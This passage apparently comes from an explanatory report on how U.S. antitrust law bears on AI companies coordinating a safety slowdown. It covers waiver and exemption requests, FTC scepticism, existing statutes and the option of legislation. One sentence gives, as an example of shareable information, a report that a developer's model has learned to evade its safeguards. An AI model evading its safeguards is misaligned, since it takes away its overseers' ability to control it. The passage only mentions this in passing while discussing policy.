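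Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

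Much of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different activities. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department assured companies that they could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this assurance does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. A report that one developer's model has learned to evade its safeguards is close to the information the agencies had in mind, while a report of how many chips a rival will use next quarter is much closer to a business plan.

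The Agri Stats settlement binds only that company, but it suggests that American enforcers are more comfortable with old, aggregated figures. Developers that wanted to verify a pause would need recent figures for each company, though an auditor could keep these to itself.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing statutes such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces antitrust risks for joint research. It considers government involvement, and possibly new legislation, important. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help, and one noted that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, published extracts from the answers but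 no tally.

Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, they would be following a law rather than an agreement with one another, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. In June, he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.
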